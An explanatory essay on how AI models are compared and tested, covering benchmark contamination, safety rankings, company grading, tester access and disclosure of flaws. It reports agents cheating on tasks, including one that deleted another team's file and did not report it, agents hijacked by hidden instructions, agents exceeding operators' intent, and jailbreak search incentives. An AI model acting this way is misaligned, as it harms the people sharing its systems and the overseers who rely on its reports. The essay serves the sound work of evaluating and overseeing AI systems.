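A developer can benefit from training on Arena data even without the exact test questions. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied how much of it came from Arena. The version with no Arena data won 23.5% of its contests on ArenaHard, a set of questions similar to those Arena's users ask, while the version with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. The experiment doesn't show that any particular company trained this way.

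Some companies received far more data from Arena than others. The researchers estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models had received 29.7% between them. On the busiest days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of contests, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from Reka, a startup. Companies also get more data by testing more private variants. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts the researchers tracked rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

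Testers can reduce contamination by keeping their questions secret, but this is harder with closed models because the tester has to send the questions to the developer's computers. Singh and colleagues note that developers who serve their own models can collect every prompt Arena's users send to those models. A regulator's questions would reach developers in the same way, and developers could keep them unless a contract or law prevented it. The regulator could test an open-weight model on its own machines without sending the developer any questions.

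The public also has to trust the tester when tests are secret. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of evaluation by organisations that hide some or all of their methods. It also warns that models can be fitted too closely to the formats and subjects popular on Arena, which keeps much less secret.

### Comparisons that test models for safety

MLCommons, a consortium that includes many AI companies, launched a safety benchmark called AILuminate in December 2024. Each model is tested on thousands of hidden requests in 12 categories of harm, such as violent crime and child sexual exploitation, and MLCommons gives developers a separate set for practice. Models get one of five grades, from poor to excellent, mostly by comparison with two reference models. To earn "very good", a model must give fewer than half as many unacceptable answers as the reference models. In the first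 round, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models earned that grade, OpenAI's GPT-4o got "good", and no model got "excellent".

Three more private comparisons appeared in the first three days of December 2026. The most detailed is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI for security flaws. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan's researchers write the test questions and keep them private, and the company collects new attacks by paying the public to break models in competitions. In the latest competition, in November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 2.8% succeeded.

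One of the benchmarks counts how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan ran 25 scenarios of this kind, repeating each version five times:

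| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank relative to its nearest rivals is uncertain, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Whitehead, apparently writing about the same tracker, reported in the headline that open models fared worst. On this test, however, the four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, and the two worst models were closed. The order changed on another test, which measured how well agents resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest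 on that test.

Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies it tests. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to developers. It is working on 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose Nemotron model did badly on the hidden-instructions test.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December, the same day as Gray Swan's tracker. The index measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and Artificial Analysis wants it to help people choose which models to use. It combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which uses common tricks for getting past refusals. Developers can practise on the public tests, but refusing every request is a poor way to score well because the index also scores responses to harmless requests.

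Two days later Arena published its own safety ranking, according to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026). Arena took 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and tested each one five times on agents built on 15 open-weight models. On average, the agents complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied least often, at 3.6%. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second at 8.4%, and another Chinese model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, came last at 44.2%.

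Arena also measured the share of requests that an agent carried out at least once in five tries. The average rose to 28.8%, and MiniMax's model reached 68.3%. If every request had the same 15% chance of being carried out on each try, the average would have been about 56%, so models tend to be fairly consistent about which requests they refuse. In 29.5% of cases, the model refused in the end but had already taken some action, which a test of only the final answer would have missed.

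These three December rankings are too recent to show how developers respond, and people could easily misjudge that response later. In Gray Swan's results, Opus 5.5 cheated much less often than Opus 5, but Anthropic had finished both models before the tracker launched. If Gray Swan had published its first results between the two releases, many people would have credited the tracker with the improvement.

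### Grades for company practices

The Future of Life Institute has graded companies in its AI Safety Index since 2024, long enough to look for change. The index covers companies' practices and includes some test results. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies.

The leaders' grades had hardly changed in a year. Anthropic got a C+ and OpenAI a C, the same grades as in July 2025, and Google DeepMind rose from a C- to a C. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01. On the usual American scale, Anthropic was just short of a B- and OpenAI just short of a C+. The institute has also changed its panel and its list of companies, so small movements don't mean much.

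Lower in the ranking, Meta rose from sixth to fourth between the two latest editions, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The institute credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework. It listed no progress by xAI, although xAI had received the same kind of public criticism and advice as Meta.

New laws may explain some of the improvement. The institute observed that five companies, including Meta, had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as compliance deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. Euro NCAP's effect is also hard to measure because it is hard to separate from the effect of new laws.

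The index has probably persuaded some companies to disclose more. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced that five leading companies had taken part in the survey for the first time. Answering a survey takes little effort, however, and companies have retreated on more demanding promises. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to stop on their own if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. Some made their pledges depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings as a sign that voluntary safety commitments were eroding before governments had replaced them with anything durable.

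Anthropic kept the highest grade despite weakening its pledge, because the other companies had weakened theirs in much the same way. Relying on rankings has this weakness in general, since if every company becomes less careful by the same amount, the order stays the same and no company is embarrassed by falling behind.

A company can also improve its grade by writing a better document. For example, the Future of Life Institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy to be of reasonable quality, but said that Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company. The institute publishes a list of ways each company could raise its score "with relatively modest effort". Some of these, such as publishing a safety framework, would be much easier to fake than a low rate of cheating by an AI agent.

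### Transparency that rose and then fell

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, grades companies only on what they disclose. Its 100 yes-or-no questions cover topics such as training data, computing power and how people use the finished model. A company could therefore get a high score for openly describing a dangerous model.

In the first edition, in October 2023, 10 companies averaged 37 points. Seven months later, 14 companies averaged 58. Much of the increase came from the grading process itself, because the researchers had asked companies to submit reports. On average, each company disclosed previously unpublished information on about 17 questions. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, went from 25 points to 75. This is probably the best evidence that AI companies will change a practice after a poor grade, at least when the change is publishing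 facts they already have.

The improvement didn't last, and the average fell to 40 in the third edition, in December 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. The fall exaggerates how much existing companies had changed, because the researchers had introduced harder questions and added companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. But the researchers also concluded that transparency had deteriorated, which their annual grades evidently weren't enough to prevent. They found that companies were least open about training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release.

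IBM's score shows that a company can be far more open than its rivals and stay in business. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may value openness more than the general public does. If so, its openness would be consistent with market discipline, though IBM might also have less to lose by revealing how it builds its models.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Rival developers have occasionally produced comparisons themselves. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed. Each published its results in August as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

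Both companies reported results unflattering to themselves. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models in many of its tests, though OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with misuse. In OpenAI's tests for invented facts, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more but got more wrong. All of these models are now obsolete.

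Each company used its own tests and settings, so the exercise didn't produce a ranking. It did show that competitors can give each other enough access for useful testing and then publish the findings. OpenAI wrote that its newer GPT-5 had improved on several of the problems, including flattery and invented facts. But OpenAI had released GPT-5 about three weeks before the results came out, so publication can't have caused those improvements. Private feedback during the exercise might have contributed, though OpenAI was already working on these faults.

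### Buyers and Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI gave businesses several reasons to be wary of DeepSeek. In simulations, hijacked agents built on DeepSeek's models sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. Even a business that cared only about its own losses had reason to take these results seriously.

CAISI also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. That growth came before CAISI published its findings, so it is not evidence of how buyers reacted to them.

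Later evidence suggests that Chinese models remained popular. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, covered their findings in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs' examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a popular programming tool. They called the trend a security risk and recommended barring the models from federal contract work, so they evidently didn't expect published warnings to be enough.

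Unfavourable government test results did not stop American businesses from buying Chinese AI, but buyers may still have considered them. A company that downloads a model can add its own filters, keep it away from sensitive systems or use it only for harmless work. Some companies may also have chosen a Chinese model that did better in CAISI's hijacking tests, such as GLM-5.2. CAISI's 2026 finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was often cheaper than its American equivalent might have encouraged some buyers.

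Adoption figures alone can't show whether CAISI's warnings worked, because no one knows how many companies would have adopted Chinese models if it had published nothing. Suppose 10% of American firms used them in 2025 and 30% did a year later. If 40% would have used them without the warnings, publication kept a quarter of the likely customers away, but if the figure would have been 30% anyway, publication had no effect.

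Researchers could learn more by comparing models with nearly identical results but different published grades, much as Duong and Scott did with the "Top Safety Pick" award for cars. Two models on either side of AILuminate's cut-off for "very good" may be almost equally safe. If they had similar prices and capabilities but the one with the better grade gained more customers, the grade would be the most likely reason.

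## Would developers stop cooperating with testers?

Testers need an AI developer's help to see more than a customer can, and a developer that does badly in a published comparison could stop helping. Hospitals and health insurers have pulled out of voluntary reporting schemes. There is no public record of an AI developer cutting off a government tester over published results. Britain's access was interrupted in 2026, but that was because of a request from the White House.

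### What developers let testers see

A tester who gets a model before release can report a fault before anyone exploits it. To measure dangerous skills, the tester also needs a version with the filters switched off, preferably one that the developer never trained to refuse. Internal documents help too, because they show which attacks the developer already knows about. Testing also takes time, since testers have to learn how to get the best performance from each new model.

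The European Union's code of practice for AI developers covers most of these needs. Companies that sign it agree to give qualified outside evaluators the model version with the fewest safeguards, the model's written reasoning, past test results, and enough time and computing power. They can skip outside evaluation if the model has already been proven comparably safe, or if they can't find evaluators after a reasonable effort.

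In 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared the code with what companies actually allowed, relying largely on the companies' own answers:

| Developer | Most open version provided | Longest unbroken access before release | Terms for publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No refusal training, no filters | 2–3 weeks | Company review and possible redaction for pre-release work |
| Anthropic | An early version of the model | Not stated | Company review and possible redaction |
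| Google DeepMind | Filters off | 3–5 weeks | Google DeepMind wrote the reports itself |
| xAI | No refusal training, no filters | More than 5 weeks | Company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai | No refusal training, no filters | Not stated | No approval needed after release |

The institute found no such terms for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

OpenAI let evaluators publish without its approval if they ran their own tests on the released model. It required approval for findings from tests done before release, because evaluators had signed confidentiality agreements. It also decided which parts of their reports appeared in its own safety documents. A company has good reasons to check a report for trade secrets or instructions that would help a criminal, but the same review lets it soften criticism. These terms are more than a year old, and a government institute may be able to negotiate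 better ones.

Unequal access would also make a comparison unfair. Suppose Oak gives testers five weeks with a model that never refuses, while Willow gives them two weeks with a model that often does. The testers will probably find more dangerous abilities in Oak's model even if the two are equally capable. Publishing the results would then penalize Oak for giving more access, and Oak would have a reason to offer only two weeks the next year.

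### Why Cleveland's report card ended

Employers, hospitals and doctors in Cleveland, Ohio, started planning a joint report card in 1989. From 1993 their voluntary scheme, Cleveland Health Quality Choice, published data on deaths, length of stay and patient satisfaction at the area's hospitals. In early 1999 the Cleveland Clinic, one of the leading hospitals, pulled out with its affiliates. That left 18 hospitals, and the scheme ended the same year.

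When the Cleveland Clinic pulled out of a hospital report-card project, its chairman of health affairs, John Clough, said, "The biggest issue really is that nobody used it" (*Cleveland Clinic, related hospitals pull out of report-card project*). He said that almost none of the organisations that contracted with the Clinic used the results, and that the Clinic preferred to spend the $2 million a year that the data cost on its own quality work. The Clinic had also complained for years that the risk adjustment underestimated how likely the sickest patients were to die, but Clough said it would probably have stayed if that had been the only problem.

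Patrick Casey, who ran a coalition of about 70 companies that bought health care, said buyers did use the data. He suspected the Clinic had other reasons for leaving. The scheme had been about to start reporting deaths within 30 days of patients leaving hospital. Its director said it had listened to the Clinic's complaints and tested extra risk adjustments, which hadn't changed the results.

Some evidence supports the Clinic's view that publication had achieved little. *Publishing hospital mortality rates does not necessarily affect market share*, a summary from the US government's health research agency (AHRQ), reports that hospitals with worse death rates than expected didn't lose market share and that patients' outcomes didn't improve. The scheme's supporters had credited it with a 30% fall in deaths from six major conditions. But *Lack of Relationship Between the Cleveland Health Quality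 Choice Project...* (Clough, Engler and colleagues, 2002) compared the city with the rest of Ohio and found no link between the scheme and the fall in deaths. Clough was hardly neutral, however, having spoken for the Clinic when it left the scheme.

If Clough's account is right, the Clinic left because the scheme cost too much for what it achieved, not because bad results were driving patients away. AI developers could make the same complaint about a comparison that customers ignore but that takes up their engineers' time.

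Health insurers have also left a voluntary scheme in large numbers. *Relationships Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMO’s Subsequent Public Disclosure* reports that 161 of the 329 American health plans that published quality scores in 1997 (49%) stopped the next year. At the time, a plan could keep its scores private and still be eligible for accreditation by the body that collected them, so it lost little by withdrawing. If the worst performers are the most likely to leave a scheme like this, its average score will rise even when nobody improves.

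### The federal lists that hospitals couldn't leave

From 1986 to 1992, the federal agency that ran Medicare published death rates for individual hospitals. Hospitals couldn't withdraw from the comparison because the agency used its own records on Medicare patients, so they attacked the figures instead.

Hospital leaders had good grounds for criticizing the figures. Klein, writing for the Commonwealth Fund, reports that officials released them before statisticians had fully adjusted them for patients' risk. Officials conceded that the information wasn't ready for the public, but the criticism continued. Hospital leaders had a very low opinion of the figures whether their hospitals' death rates were high or low, so they weren't just making excuses for bad results.

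Congress's audit office also found serious faults (GAO, 1988). The Medicare agency sorted patients into 17 groups by diagnosis, but death rates varied widely between the illnesses within many groups, so a hospital that treated the deadlier illnesses in a group could look worse than it was. The agency also lacked detailed clinical data on individual patients. It had made some improvements, such as regrouping the diagnoses and reporting several years of results for each hospital, but it was only beginning to check whether its ratings matched the quality of care.

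*Death and reputation* (Mennemeyer, Morrisey and Howard, 1997) found that the lists changed how many patients used each hospital only very slightly. The government abandoned the lists in 1993. The agency's successor later tried again with just two measures, deaths within 30 days of admission for heart attacks and for heart failure.

Compulsory access would therefore solve only part of an AI regulator's problem. If the regulator's scores were as crude as the early Medicare figures, developers could discredit the comparison without refusing to take part.

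### Washington interrupts Britain's access

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until US agencies had reviewed them. A senior US official quoted by Kelly explained that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Stan (2026) reported the same reason in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) gave another reason: the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

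*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that the Trump administration had reversed the request, so developers could again give models to AISI before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days.

The stated reason for the interruption was national priority, not fear of what AISI might publish, though officials may have had other reasons. Kelly also described it as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, so the White House's request may not explain both gaps in access. But nothing on record connects either gap to a published result.

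OpenAI's behaviour suggests that developers can tolerate some bad publicity. AISI published unflattering findings about GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but before December it still tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off, which would have needed OpenAI's help. However, outsiders can't tell whether AISI held back anything that would have angered the company more.

Developers also have a political reason to keep cooperating. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, described their voluntary work with testers as part of an attempt to prevent strict British and American rules. A company that stopped cooperating after a bad score would give legislators a good argument for making tests compulsory.

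### How much access is publication worth?

Suppose a model has 20 serious flaws, and testers with full access find all of them. If they report the flaws in confidence, the developer fixes 80%. If they publish the model's results beside its rivals', the developer fixes 95% of the flaws they find but also cuts their access, so they find only 10. If the law guarantees access, testers can publish and still find all 20.

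| | Flaws found | Share of those fixed | Flaws fixed | Flaws remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential results, voluntary access | 20 | 80% | 16 | 4 |
| Published results, reduced access | 10 | 95% | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Published results, compulsory access | 20 | 95% | 19 | 1 |

With these invented numbers, publishing is the worst choice when access is voluntary and the best when it is compulsory. Under voluntary access, publishing would lead to more fixes than confidentiality only if testers still found at least 17 of the 20 flaws.

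Confidentiality looks much worse if developers ignore private warnings. Among Wisconsin's low-scoring hospitals, 88% worked to reduce bleeding after a public report, compared with 27% after a private one. If developers responded at the same rates, private reporting would fix about 5 of the 20 flaws. Publishing would fix about 9, even if it led testers to find only half as many flaws.

Wisconsin's experience with hospitals is probably too pessimistic a guide to AI, because a hospital could ignore a private report, whereas AISI works directly with developers before release. OpenAI, for example, changed GPT-5.5's protections after AISI broke them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. The share of these that developers fixed would be the most useful number for deciding whether confidentiality works, and AISI could publish it without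 describing the vulnerabilities themselves.

The case for giving testers a legal right of access is strong either way. An institute without that right has the most need to publish, but also the most to lose by offending the developer, which could withdraw its access. A regulator with legal powers could publish without that risk, though it might have less need to.

### What British law could and couldn't secure

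In *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed AISI's lack of access powers among ten gaps in British AI law that it wants the government to close. It warned that voluntary cooperation also doesn't guarantee that a company will act when it and the government disagree about a model's safety. In September the committee had told four leading developers that it might ask them whether safety tests before release should be compulsory, according to its *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026).

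The government has been slower to support such powers. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get them, the minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). The inspection clause that ministers proposed in October 2026 suggests they have since become more willing to use the law.

A British law might not have prevented the September interruption. As the committee notes, most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's legal reach. Britain could require companies to give access before selling a model in the country. But if the US government told an American company to withhold a model and the British government demanded it, the company might delay its British launch. In July, MPs on another committee had warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies"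 for important technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. The European Union, which already has powers to demand access, could face the same problem, though a company would find it harder to give up such a large market.

Parliament could also make refusing a test more embarrassing. In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called on the next government to name developers that didn't submit their models for pre-release testing. If a regulator published refusals next to scores, a developer could no longer escape a bad result by quietly dropping out, as the American health plans did. The government would need to say when another country had blocked a test, so that it didn't blame the developer for that country's decision.

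### Would developers still be candid?

A law can make a company hand over a model and its documents, but making an engineer volunteer a concern is much harder. Suppose an engineer at Willow suspects that the model's filters fail when a user spreads a request over several conversations. Testers may confirm this in an afternoon if the engineer mentions it, but they may never find it if the company's lawyers have told staff to answer only the questions they are asked.

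Developers could cancel out the benefit of compulsory access by giving testers guarded answers. If testers found only 15 of the 20 flaws and the developer fixed 95% of those, it would fix about 14, compared with 16 under confidential, voluntary testing.

OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in October 2026 made candour with outside testers a public issue. OpenAI said it fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how they had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the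 firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

It's hard to judge from outside who is right. A company can reasonably limit what staff share, even with an evaluator it has invited in. But the dispute could make other employees more careful about what they tell METR, whoever is right. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. Neither side blames a published score, so keeping test results confidential wouldn't obviously have prevented the dispute.

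Lawsuits give companies another reason to be careful. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which METR had investigated, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The same month, several non-profits sued five AI companies to stop them from developing more advanced models. The non-profits cite company leaders' warnings about the danger, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. A company lawyer could reasonably conclude that a frank remark to a tester might be used in court.

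Comparative publication could make developers less willing to cooperate. If a regulator reported that Oak blocked 95% of attacks and Willow blocked 60%, someone harmed by Willow's model could argue that better protection had been available and Willow hadn't used it. That would give Willow more reason both to improve its safeguards and to tell the regulator as little as possible. But secrecy also carries legal risk, since a company that hid a known flaw would look worse in court than one that had reported and fixed it.

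Developers have voluntarily reported some safety problems. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026), Britain's AI minister, told Parliament about several cases that summer in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended, including incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported. The American government is moving towards mandatory reporting, and its new AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents. A reporting duty makes it riskier to hide an incident, but does less to encourage engineers to share suspicions about incidents that might happen.

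Legislators could encourage companies to be open with safety regulators by barring people who sue a company from using what it tells the regulator, while still letting them prove the same facts with other evidence. Customers with complaints would lose some useful evidence, so the protection should cover only honest and complete reports. Engineers would also need protection from their employers, and *Guardrails for growth* lists weak whistleblower protection as another of the ten gaps.

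## What published results reveal to attackers and competitors

Capability leakage occurs when published test results give attackers or competitors useful knowledge. A result can show which model is most useful for doing harm, which has the weakest safeguards, how a safeguard fails, or how a developer achieved an advance.

A comparative table shows which model is strongest and which has the weakest safeguards. It can do this without explaining how to defeat a safeguard or build a better model, information that is usually much more dangerous.

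### What a criminal could learn from a table

Suppose a table shows that Oak's model completes more attack tasks than any rival. A criminal could probably have guessed that from Oak's advertising or found out by trying the model. The score may also be for a version that criminals can't buy, such as those without safeguards that AISI tested on Zero Energy. Results go out of date quickly too. Z.ai, for example, replaced GLM-5.2 after about two months.

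A score for an unreleased model reveals more than a score for a released one, because outsiders can't test the unreleased model themselves. A foreign intelligence service could use the score to work out which company's weights are most worth stealing, and competitors could learn from it that a new level of skill is within reach.

A table comparing models' safeguards would save a criminal some searching. If one of ten models will help with a certain crime, someone trying them in random order would need 5.5 attempts on average to find it, but only one with the table. The saving is small if each attempt takes an hour, but larger if developers ban accounts that make suspicious requests. For a closed model, the information is useful to the criminal until the developer improves its filters.

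More detailed scores reveal more to attackers. If a regulator reports that Willow's model blocks 60% of harmful cyber requests, an attacker learns that the model is worth trying. If the regulator reports separate scores for 30 kinds of request, and the model blocks almost nothing in one of them, the attacker also learns which kind of request is likely to work.

The news that testers found a jailbreak can help attackers even if the method isn't published. Suppose a criminal would need 40 hours to search for a jailbreak, and success would be worth 100 hours of work. If the criminal thinks the search has a 20% chance of success, its expected value is only 20 hours, so it isn't worth starting. If a regulator announces that its testers succeeded and the criminal raises that estimate to 60%, the expected value rises to 60 hours and the search becomes worthwhile. The developer can prevent this by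 fixing the weakness before the announcement.

### What happens when researchers publish software flaws

Security researchers have argued about this problem for decades. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, allows time for a patch (a repair that users install), and then publishes. Other researchers prefer to publish at once, sometimes with working attack code, to make the company fix the flaw sooner.

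Publishing security flaws seems to make companies fix them faster. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For a company with a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day, disclosure would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40. Companies fixed flaws faster when CERT, a well-known coordination centre for computer security, had disclosed them. Companies may respond more to an authoritative publisher, but CERT may also have picked flaws that they would have taken more seriously anyway.

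Publication can also increase attacks. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, describe two opposing effects. More attackers learn about the flaw and get tools to exploit it, but more users protect themselves. Here is a simplified example in which each attacker who knows about a flaw tries it on 100 computers:

| | Attackers who know | Computers still exposed | Successful attacks |
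|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 200 | 90% | 18,000 |
| After, if users patch quickly | 600 | 20% | 12,000 |
| After, if users patch slowly | 600 | 60% | 36,000 |

Because publication triples the number of attackers here, it reduces harm only if the exposed share falls below 30%.

The researchers counted actual attacks on 328 flaws, using records from 14 decoy computers collected over nine short periods in 2002 and 2003. Attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication and then fell rapidly. When a company patched a flaw that was already public, attacks fell, though they later rose slowly again. But when it patched a secret flaw, attacks spiked before declining, perhaps because attackers used the patch to find the flaw.

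The evidence on secret flaws is thin because the sample contained 38 of them at the start and only five by the end. Decoys also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation, which are the ones a bank or government might fear most.

Secrecy doesn't guarantee safety either. Schneier (2012), in *Studying Zero-Day Attacks*, quotes the summary of a study that searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. Researchers hadn't previously known that 11 of these had been used in such attacks. Attackers can therefore find flaws without the help of publication, though the study doesn't show that publishing a flaw is harmless.

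Publishing a working attack method is riskier than publishing a warning. SC Media reported that researchers released demonstration attack code for a critical flaw in a Fortinet security product the week after the company patched it. Attacks on decoy computers began six days after the release, and every recorded attacker had adapted the published code, some with barely any changes. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes research in which releasing attack code before a patch seemed to hurt companies' security, with the caveat that the code may partly have helped defenders notice attacks that were already happening.

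### Copies that nobody can recall

The developer of a closed model can sometimes do better than a software company because it can repair the model for every customer at once, with nothing for them to install. If the repair works, the exposed share in the table above falls to zero before publication. Attackers also can't inspect the change on the developer's computers. But the repair may fail against a slightly different attack, so the regulator should test it before publishing. AISI wanted to do this for GPT-5.5 but couldn't complete the check.

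An open-weight model's developer can release a better version but can't recall the old one. People with flawed copies of ordinary software usually want to fix them because they are the potential victims, but a criminal who has downloaded a model that helps with attacks has no reason to replace it with one that refuses.

A published jailbreak for an open-weight model remains usable permanently, but it often helps attackers little because people who run the model themselves can bypass its safeguards anyway. Delaying publication of a low refusal score would therefore protect few people.

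Hijacking is different because the victim runs the model. If a regulator published a way to hijack agents built on Willow's open-weight model, every business using the model would have to add protection or switch to another version. Some would be slow, as they are with software patches. The regulator could safely publish a broad hijacking score to help businesses choose a model, but publishing the method could leave them open to attack for months or years.

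### What Canada advises testers to withhold

Canada's ISED advises evaluators to be as transparent as they can by default, but notes that they may need to withhold test material that contains dangerous knowledge, insights from attacks on models, and questions that developers could train on. Most of this concerns the design of a test rather than its result. The guidance also lists comparing systems among the benefits of clear reporting, so it doesn't conflict with comparative publication.

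How much to share depends on the audience:

- The public should get enough to understand and judge a result. For a weapons test, evaluators could explain how they wrote and checked the questions, and perhaps invent harmless examples, without releasing the real ones.
- Trusted bodies, such as governments and designated evaluation networks, can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls. This can include the methods behind a jailbreak.
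- Developers may need the full details of a weakness so they can fix it.

ISED also asks evaluators to consider what readers could infer from the information they release. This is good advice, but it is hard to follow when several testers publish results about the same model. One tester might report which kind of request gets past the safeguards, another might report which version is weakest, and an attacker could combine the two.

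Trusted bodies also have to keep the material safe. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near-misses.

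### The evidence Anthropic removed

Competitors have little use for a jailbreak, but they want to know how a rival improves its models so quickly. This became a public dispute in November 2026, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get employee-like access. Anthropic explained that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR interviewed staff and saw training data of this kind, test scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model.

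METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz gives the range for this speed-up as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of it.

The public got these conclusions without most of the evidence behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It noted that much of the redacted evidence had several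 plausible interpretations, which makes it more important for other experts to see it.

Anthropic doesn't always use its power to redact. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic could have blocked their review for METR but removed nothing, although they had seen much less internal information. Earlier that year, METR studied the risk of rogue AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies held back nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. Companies therefore seem able to tolerate a good deal being published about risk, and seem most protective of information about how they make progress.

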